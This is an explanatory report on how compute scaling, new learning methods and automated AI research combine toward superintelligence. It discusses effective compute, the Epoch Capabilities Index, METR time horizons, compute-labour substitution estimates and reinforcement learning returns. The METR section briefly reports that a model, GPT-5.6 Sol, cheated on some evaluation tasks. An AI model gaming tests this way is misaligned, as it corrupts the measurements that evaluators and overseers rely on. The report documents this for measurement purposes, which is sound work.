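# How scaling, new learning methods and automated AI research interact on the way to superintelligence

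## The three routes and how their progress is measured

Developers can make AI more capable by three main routes. They can scale up, using more computing power, larger models and more data. They can find new ways for models to learn. They can also automate part of the research, so that today's AI systems help design the next ones. AI companies pursue all three at once, and progress on one changes the pace of the others. For instance, a better learning method lets developers train a more capable model on the same chips, and more chips let automated researchers test more ideas. The strength of these links affects how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

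*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind, places human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum. It defines human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), as a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. The report's rough benchmark is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, whom the AI must reliably outperform in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to 2010 because the experts could otherwise build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't qualify however good it is, because it works in only one domain. Current models already exceed people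 at some tasks and trail them at others, so the first human-level system will already be superhuman in many respects.

### The routes, with an example of each

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is the standard example of scaling. It had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2 and much the same design, and it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Size alone is a poor guide to a model's ability, because training data matters too. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained on too little data for their size. Scaling also includes using more compute after training, when a model answers a question.

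New learning methods are easiest to understand by comparison with the current one. In pretraining, a large transformer, a type of neural network, learns to predict a vast body of human-written text piece by piece. Developers then refine the network, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. After that, its parameters stay fixed. When it runs, it can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The addition of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning is a recent example of this second route. According to Genewein and colleagues, the training stages after pretraining have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

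The third route is to automate AI research, in part or in full. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose programs, tests them and builds on the best. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that uses most of a neural network's compute. It has also found improvements to chip circuits that went into production.

Genewein and colleagues divide the second route into evolutions of the present paradigm, some of which they expect human-level AI to need, and paradigm shifts, which replace the core of the method. Evolutions include longer working memory, continual learning (where a model goes on learning once in use) and training for decisions in interactive environments. Examples of paradigm shifts are a wholly new architecture or optimisation procedure, spiking neurons on brain-like chips, and perhaps pretraining by reinforcement learning from the start.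 The boundary is blurry. Continual learning counts as an evolution largely because a big research community already works on it with frontier-scale models, and a radical enough solution might look like a new paradigm in hindsight. The distinction is still useful to forecasters, who can say something about evolutions by looking at current research but have no method for dating a paradigm shift.

They also describe a fourth route, in which superintelligence emerges from large collectives of cooperating AI agents, a possible rival to the other three.

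Genewein and colleagues argue that none of these routes blocks another and that an advance on one may speed up the rest, so that gains compound. The pace can differ between routes; a ceiling on scaling, for example, would push more people to look for a new paradigm. This position is reasoned, but the evidence for it is uneven. Only scaling has a long enough record to fit a forecasting model to. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI that then helps more, has no historical precedent at full strength, and they allow that it could explode, fizzle out or do anything in between.

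### Effective compute

Effective compute measures the combined effect of scaling and better algorithms. It is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Algorithmic efficiency therefore doubles when a new method reaches that level with half the compute. A company that keeps its 1,000 chips and doubles its algorithmic efficiency can do what would earlier have taken 2,000 chips.

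Genewein and colleagues build the growth of effective compute from three factors. Hardware improvements give about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year. Investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times a year. Those two multiply to 3.75, which agrees well with the roughly fourfold annual growth in the compute behind the largest training runs over the past decade. Algorithms contribute a factor of 3:

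1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to a factor of 10 a year. At that pace, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade.

Some of these factors are more certain than others. The hardware figure is based on six decades of data, and Genewein and colleagues think it is perhaps the least uncertain. The investment figure is based on only one decade of rising budgets, which cannot grow indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026 (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models), estimated that continued scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms would still give a combined growth factor of 4.5 a year.

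Estimates differ most for algorithmic progress. Ho and others (2025), cited by Genewein and colleagues, estimate a gain of about a factor of 6 a year across a range of benchmarks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower measure, the training needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss. Algorithmic progress cut that by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. If the yearly gain is 6 instead of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 22.5 a year, and after five years it is 32 times what it would be with a gain of 3.

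Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each estimate counts as performance. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn much of their skill at science problems and code. An efficiency figure based on loss therefore leaves those gains out. GPT-2's performance is also a very low standard by now, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would allow for efficiency gains that vary with scale.

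All of these averages may lag behind recent progress. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the series and finds a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times faster. Extra compute and better algorithms both lower loss, so the curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The steeper part also covers less than a year.

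### Elasticity

Growth rates describe how fast each input rises. Economists measure the effect of that rise with elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input goes up by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory gives its researchers 10% more compute for experiments, hires nobody, and gets about 4% more useful improvements, the elasticity is about 0.4. If it stayed at 0.4, doubling experimental compute would multiply improvements by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, whereas with an elasticity of 1 it would double them.

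Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. Suppose 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability raises research output by 0.8%. Then 1% more efficiency raises research output by 0.4%. Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on the size of such products. Elasticities also change over time, so an estimate from one year can be wrong for the next. In the laboratory example, once the laboratory has far more compute than its staff can use, the next 10% will add much less than 4%.

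A percentage makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, which compute has. A model's capability is harder to express on such a scale, and the field relies on two measures that handle this problem differently. Cunningham and colleagues use the first but consider both flawed.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test can follow AI over many years, because early models score near zero on hard tests and recent models score near full marks on easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by stitching many benchmarks together. The method estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time, using the overlaps where several models took the same tests:

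expected score = σ(a × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and *a* describes how sharply a given benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Capability and difficulty enter the formula only through their difference. Adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would change no prediction, so calling a model with 160 points "twice as capable" as one with 80 is meaningless. This is why Cunningham and colleagues, when they calibrate their model with the index, calculate how one additional unit, rather than a 1% increase, affects research productivity.

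The top scores are now close together. Epoch AI (November 2026), in "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026", gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Lee's earlier breakdown, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had put the same model at 166, so a gap of two or three points between figures from different dates deserves little weight. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

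A single overall score doesn't show where a model is stronger or weaker. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record of 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. The index is also biased towards questions with checkable answers, because its benchmarks favour them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, and the two leaders, which were nearly equal on the index, finished 17 percentage points apart. The same bias affects claims about how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI capabilities on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on work with less easily verified answers may not have sped up as much.

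### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress in a more intuitive unit, human time. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

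A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon may still fail a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

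The measure is famous for its trend. METR estimated in March 2025 that horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. For models released since 2024, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and reports that the ECI also began to climb about twice as fast in early 2024. The doubling times are more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

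However, a time horizon can double steadily without ability improving steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for an AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AI systems. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a small gain in ability, while going from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger gain.

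The measure has been running out of tasks at the top of its range. METR called results above 16 hours unreliable with the suite it used through mid-2026. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem by cheating on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if METR dropped those runs, and more than 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

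Unlike most jobs, the tasks are also self-contained and a program can score them, and the people METR times do them without the background a regular employee would have. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, without METR measurements of the same models. It is plausible that horizons are shorter on internal work, since METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

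METR's November 2026 update to the suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of them close to the work of an AI researcher (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. The staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review.

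## How more compute produces better algorithms

The two factors of effective compute, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, are linked because developers use compute to find better algorithms. Suppose a researcher thinks that a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, will save compute. She can rarely prove it on paper, so she trains one small model with the old optimizer and one with the new, and compares them. If the new one does better, she repeats the test on larger models, since a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. A company with more chips can run more of these tests at once, on models closer in size to those it plans to release.

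More compute can also make an existing algorithm more useful. Some improvements save the same share of compute at every model size, but others save little on small models and much more on large ones, so developers who scale up benefit more from ideas they already had.

### How much compute goes to research

Only a small part of the compute that AI companies buy for development goes into the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running its models. The final training runs for the models it released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million. The other 90% of the research and development spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

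The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. The reports put research compute at $1 billion after spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and counted $2 billion.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies much smaller than OpenAI, disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) calculates from these filings that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40% of its training cost comes from one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

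The remainder also includes spending on synthetic data and unreleased models, so only part of it goes to experiments. Because it is a share of spending, it also doesn't show how many operations the experiments used. They get fewer operations per dollar than final runs because chips sit idle while researchers debug code or wait between runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If the split stayed the same, its spending on experiments would also roughly triple.

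### Algorithms that gain from scale

The usual figure for algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, comes partly from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. They estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular innovations.

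Gundlach and colleagues measure innovations by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method raises algorithmic efficiency. Earlier work generally treated this gain as one number for each innovation, but they let it vary with the amount of compute.

The researchers first removed or replaced one component of a small Transformer at a time (an ablation) and measured how many times more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, positional encodings (which tell the model the order of the words), normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most of these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the choice between common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped, so a model with all the improvements achieved only a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying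 the individual gains, including that of the Transformer design itself.

Next, they trained families of models at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. One family was a modern Transformer. Another was a "retro" Transformer with four later components changed back to older versions. The third was an LSTM, the type of network that researchers commonly used for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. For each family they fitted a curve:

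loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, 1.9 is the loss that they assume no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are constants for each family. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times the compute, the removable part of the loss falls by about 19% for the modern Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. This difference compounds, so the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels and 29 times as much to reach the stronger one. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives a factor of about 77. The two Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the later components helped about as much on a large model as on a small one.

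A change in how developers divide compute between model size and data also became more valuable with scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3 each. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published formulas, without training models, that the benefit of this correction is small near the sizes Kaplan's team had tested and grows at larger ones.

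For a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they estimate that efficiency improved by a factor of 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 from everything else they counted. Together these multiply to about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain when measured logarithmically. This conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues, who attribute efficiency gains largely to the accumulation of many incremental changes.

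The total is very uncertain because it extends curves from tiny models to a budget many thousands of times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout that range. The estimated share from scale-dependent changes may even be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay by J. Tillman, cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute. One estimated a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations, and the other estimated a gain of 20 at 10^20.

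### What a gain of 3 a year depends on

An estimate of yearly algorithmic progress should state the amount of training compute it applies to. For a developer training with only 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 20-fold over the whole decade, or roughly 1.3-fold a year. Hardware improved more than that over the same period.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also found slow progress at small scale, using a different method. They combined model designs published between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain over the period and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain, although the two together gave only about a 15-fold gain. Patel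 and Han warn that these small runs miss some of the benefit of newer designs, because many design changes are meant to stop large training runs from breaking down, a problem small runs don't have. Careful data filtering, by contrast, may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text.

Measured efficiency growth also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The growth relative to the LSTM requires no new inventions, because the LSTM's disadvantage grows with compute.

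Some of the factor of 3 a year usually credited to better algorithms probably came from the growth in compute itself. If investment stopped growing, that factor would probably shrink, and effective compute would grow by less than the factor of 4.5 a year that hardware and an unchanged algorithmic factor would give. Tillman, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, estimates that between 2017 and 2025 efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose budgets kept pace with the frontier. At a constant 10^18 operations, it would have doubled every 13 months, and nearly all of that slower progress came from the Transformer.

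Scale may also make good ideas easier to recognise. A new method usually has to beat an old one that researchers have spent years tuning. At small scale that tuning can hide the new method's modest advantage, but Tillman points out that even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by an obvious margin. On this view, larger experiments partly make up for a lack of research judgment. They may also reveal improvements that smaller experiments could not, so slow past progress at a fixed scale doesn't show how fast progress would be at a much larger one.

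### Labour and compute in the research process

If AI systems took over research, a company could have a thousand times as much research labour long before it had a thousand times as many chips. How much faster algorithms would improve depends on how well labour can replace experimental compute. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

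F is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. (It is unrelated to the S-shaped function σ in the Epoch Capabilities Index.) The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

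Take equal weights and start with one unit of each input, so that F is 1. Then raise labour 1,000-fold and leave compute alone:

- With σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2.
- With σ = 1, F is the square root of 1,000, or about 32.
- With σ = 2, F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

The gap between these cases widens as labour grows:

| Labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
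|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

When the inputs are complements, more labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. At σ = 0.5, research effort could at most double, even with unlimited labour. But a tenfold increase in labour gives fairly similar results in all three columns, so it is hard to tell from records of ordinary company growth which column is right.

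The result also depends on the weights given to compute and labour. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute makes up 59% to 75% of AI companies' research spending and labour the rest. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should equal its elasticity, so they use about 0.67 for compute. Doubling experimental compute would then raise research effort about 1.6-fold (2^0.67). With σ = 1, 1,000 times the labour would raise it about 10-fold, compared with 32-fold if the weights were equal.

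Doubling research effort less than doubles the pace of progress if researchers duplicate one another's work. Whether faster progress then sustains itself depends on the returns to research effort. Some models leave out experimental compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models only the replacement of human labour by AI labour.

### Two estimates from the same data

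Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ at leading AI companies. A company that keeps its costs down will use more compute per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to compute. If their relative price rises by 1%, compute per researcher should rise by σ%. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ by comparing the two over time:

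ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024, which gives fewer than 30 yearly observations. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business data provider, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. The most reliable wage data came from company accounts, and the rest came from job postings and salary websites.

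With K as plain compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. In place of compute they put the number of such experiments a company can afford:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x accounts for researchers' ability to extrapolate from smaller experiments. If they can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run as from the run itself, x is 1,000. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

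The results differ because the two versions use different prices for compute. One uses the price of an operation, which fell sharply relative to researchers' wages. Companies shifted spending toward compute as that price fell, which suggests that they could substitute compute for researchers. The other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that this price rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share on compute, so they probably couldn't replace it with more researchers.

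Neither estimate is strong. For the second, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, as reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI's later breakdown adds to the doubt, because OpenAI's final training runs used only a fraction of the $3 billion recorded as training compute, and final runs' share of spending varied between companies.

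In Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks, the second estimate stayed near or below zero. The first stayed above 1 in most checks, including one limited to DeepMind, which has the best wage data. It fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes.

### Whether small experiments are enough

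The disagreement is about x and whether better researchers could raise it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that they could. Researchers need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Abundant AI labour could also design better experiments, end failing runs early and improve the code at every stage.

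Davidson also doubts that values of σ from other industries apply to AI research. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which he calculates would limit the speed-up of AI research to about sixfold even with unlimited labour. He finds any limit below tenfold implausible. The manufacturing estimates come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of 2, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They are also based on the number of workers and don't account for smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

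Even if this is true of small experiments, a sceptic can argue that the important ones are near the frontier. Better algorithms also improve the frontier model, so the number of experiments a company can run at that level stays the same. Davidson replies that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he argues that it did not.

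Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken that answer. Measured efficiency could have kept rising because developers were using the Transformer at ever larger scales, even if they were discovering less. Small experiments also misled the field in one clear case. Kaplan's team gave wrong advice on model size and data partly because its test models were small, and the error wasted more compute as developers scaled up. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and reports that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

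Gundlach and colleagues needed only three days on eight older chips to show that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. A comparison at one small size would have greatly understated that advantage, but testing a series of sizes revealed the trend. This is decent evidence that careful small experiments can identify which algorithms will gain from scale, though researchers might still not have known in advance which algorithms to test, or how to tune a design that nobody had used before. The field took years to learn how to scale Transformers well.

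In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They think the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but say nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow that much.

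Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to test how compute affects algorithmic progress. A company could randomly assign compute budgets to groups of researchers and measure how much each group improves its algorithms. Without random assignment, the best researchers might get the most compute, which would make compute look more useful than it is. Developers could also test whether algorithms that worked in small training runs also work in large ones.

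The most decisive test would give some teams a hundred times as much compute for experiments as others of similar ability, then use each team's best algorithm in a training run near the frontier. If the algorithms from the teams with less compute performed about as well as the rest, labour could replace much of the compute that companies now use for experiments. If they did better at small scale but worse at large scale, adding researchers would help little without more chips. With AI agents as the researchers, a company could also vary the amount of labour, over a far wider range than it could with people. The obstacle is that few organisations outside the leading AI companies have enough compute for the final training runs.

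## How new learning methods change what compute can buy

Compute helps developers find better algorithms, which in turn change how much they gain from more compute. A new method can give a constant gain at every scale, or it can make the scaling curve steeper, so that its advantage grows with compute. It can also give developers a new way to use compute. Reinforcement learning did this for language models, and adding compute to it produced large improvements at first because developers had used so little for it before.

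### Constant gains and steeper curves

Developers predict the result of a large training run from a scaling law, a curve fitted to smaller runs:

loss = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

This has the same form as the curves for the LSTM and the Transformer, with L₀ in place of 1.9. The loss above L₀ is the reducible loss. A constant gain lowers A. A steeper curve has a larger exponent α, so each doubling of compute removes a larger share of the reducible loss.

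Small differences in the exponent matter over a long scale-up. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.05) with an old method and as C^(−0.06) with a new one, and the two perform equally at today's budget. A developer then multiplies compute by S. To match the new method, the old one would need its compute multiplied by a larger factor, X:

X^(−0.05) = S^(−0.06), so X = S^1.2

The new method's advantage is X ÷ S, or S^0.2. The table compares it with a constant gain of 5.

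| Growth in compute | Constant gain | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| 100-fold | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5 | 16 |
| 100,000,000-fold | 5 | 40 |

The constant gain helps more until compute has grown about 3,000-fold. After a millionfold scale-up, 50% of the original reducible loss remains with the old method and 44% with the new one. That gap is small, but the curves are so shallow that the old method would need 16 times as much compute to close it.

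The Transformer is the best-measured historical case of a steeper scaling curve. Using the exponents Gundlach and colleagues found, every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 6. They found almost no difference in slope between the optimizers Adam and SGD.

It is unclear whether developers can steepen the curve again. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that current language models share fixed exponents and that changes to data or design mostly affect the coefficient A. In this theory, one part of the reducible loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time, and another as the inverse cube root of model size if the model has the best proportions. If developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, each grows with the square root of compute, so the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

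A method that lowered only the coefficient in this law could still be valuable. Because the curve is shallow, a 10% reduction would cut the compute needed for the same result by 47%.

Liu and Gore's formula fits three families of language models well, but other measurements give different exponents. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for the Transformer, well below the formula's 1/6 (about 0.167), while the Chinchilla study's 0.154 is close to it. The two studies used different data and split text into pieces differently. Liu and Gore also expect their formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, and Gundlach and colleagues used very small ones.

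Evidence that other changes can alter the slope comes mainly from theory and simplified models. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) tested five optimizer variants on a simple regression problem that theorists use to study scaling. The exponent for model size was about 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with the most sophisticated optimizer. They leave open whether this result carries over to large language models and note evidence that the advantage may shrink with scale. In a study that Liu and Gore cite, Muon, a newer optimizer for language models, appears to give a constant gain rather than a steeper slope.

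*Effective Frontiers* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that data selection could also steepen the curve, either by removing some training data or by presenting it in a better order. So far the practical differences between datasets look moderate. In one large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency.

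### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program decides which of the model's attempts earn a reward. Developers used little compute for this at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

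This new use of compute kept capabilities rising while OpenAI had trouble with pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later stages of training.

Reinforcement learning also taught models to make good use of longer reasoning, so developers could improve results by using more compute at run time as well as in training. Ord considers run-time compute the larger source of recent gains in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its predecessor and found that reinforcement learning helped somewhat even at equal reasoning length, but that reasoning for about 30 times as long helped much more.

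Ord's later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), uses charts that OpenAI published for o1 to compare the effects of adding compute at run time and adding it to reinforcement learning. With 100 times as much compute at run time, o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for o3 is consistent with this, since a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning across o1 and o3 raised scores from about 26% to 88%.

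Despite these poor returns, scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile at first because it added little to total training compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. Ord therefore expected scaling with so little added compute to end after perhaps another 10- or 100-fold increase beyond GPT-5.

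Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these estimates depend on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better algorithms can also improve the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, performance improved more than twice as fast with compute under their own training recipe, ScaleRL, as under GRPO, a widely used method, though at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was such a small part of the budget.

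Khatri and colleagues provide the most detailed public measurements of where the returns fall. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters, and fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate on mathematics problems it had not trained on:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

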